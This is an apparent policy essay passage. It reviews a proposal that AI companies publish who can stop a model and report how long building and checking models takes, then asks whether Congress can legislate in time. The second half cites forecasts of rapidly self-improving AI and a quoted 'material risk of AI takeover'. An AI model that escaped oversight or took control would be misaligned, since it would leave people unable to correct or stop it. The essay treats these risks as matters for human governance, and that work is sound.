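Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an AI company start with a step that needs nobody else's consent, by publishing who inside it can stop a model, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when the company builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An adequate disclosure would include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders could measure, and a way of stopping that somebody had used or tested. A company that had never stopped anything should say so.

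The next step would be a contract that gave an outsider the power to stop a model. The last would be a law making the arrangement binding on everyone. The paper examines fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to missile inspections, and finds that almost all began with one party adopting one rule. Banking supervision, for example, began by agreement among the banks and later became compulsory. The finding is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since a list of well-known mechanisms is likely to leave out voluntary rules that led to nothing. The companies' 2023 promises haven't yet become federal law.

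To address the problem of pace, the paper proposes that each company publish two "clocks", the time it takes to build a model and the time it takes to check one. If a company needs 120 days to build a model and 60 days to check it, the checkers can easily keep up. If AI cuts the building time to 45 days while checking still takes 60, the company will build eight models in 360 days but its checkers will finish only six. Two models will go unchecked unless the checkers hurry.

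Legislators could judge better from these figures than from a time horizon whether oversight was keeping up. The figures would also be easy to manipulate, because the quickest way to shorten a check is to leave out parts of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly guard against this by asking companies to count the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them, but an outsider would still need to see what the checkers had done.

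Under the proposal, publishing the clocks wouldn't require anyone to slow down. That makes it easier for a company to go first, but a company could also publish alarming numbers and carry on. Only a contract or a law would let somebody else act on those numbers.

### Whether there is still time

METR's findings about Anthropic in November 2026 led several forecasters to expect dramatic changes sooner. In the baseline scenario of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, AI now rapidly improves itself in 2027. Zvi's *AI #194* quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, thinks Congress has "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

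Some people in AI safety have given up on legislation because they have concluded it can't arrive in time. In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the *Guardian*, also doubts that lawmakers can keep up, saying that the technology is moving too fast for even its builders to understand. The delays of nearly two years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and SB 53 give this pessimism some support.

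In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this despair defeatist and premature. They were writing in the week that California released its proposals and Representative Lori Trahan published a new version of her FRONTIER Act. The bill would set a federal minimum for AI rules and treat self-improving AI as a new kind of catastrophic risk.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts the votes an AI bill would need. After the November elections, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all supported the bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. President Trump could then veto it. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks Congress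 is unlikely at the moment to override a veto of a strong bill. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), also expects legislation to be hard to pass, partly because Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back.

But Wiblin thinks Congress could pass narrower measures that both parties like, such as making companies protect their models' weights from Chinese spies. He sees signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and "kill switches" might also win enough votes. Congress could attach some of these measures to bills it has to pass anyway, which are harder for a president to veto.

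A comprehensive licensing law may still be worth working on even though Congress probably won't pass and implement one within a year. If a useful law takes 18 months and there is a 40 per cent chance that a disaster comes first, the law could still help in the other 60 per cent of cases. Giving up on it makes sense only if the same people could do more good some other way. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi treats superintelligence in 2027 as a real possibility but less likely than not. He criticises plans that assume more time than that, and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

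A bill that can't pass now may pass suddenly after a scandal, as Sarbanes's did, so someone has to write it beforehand. The danger is that legislators will adopt whatever text is ready. In the weeks after an AI disaster, they might well pass a shutdown power without a deadline for the courts, or a compute threshold that is already out of date.
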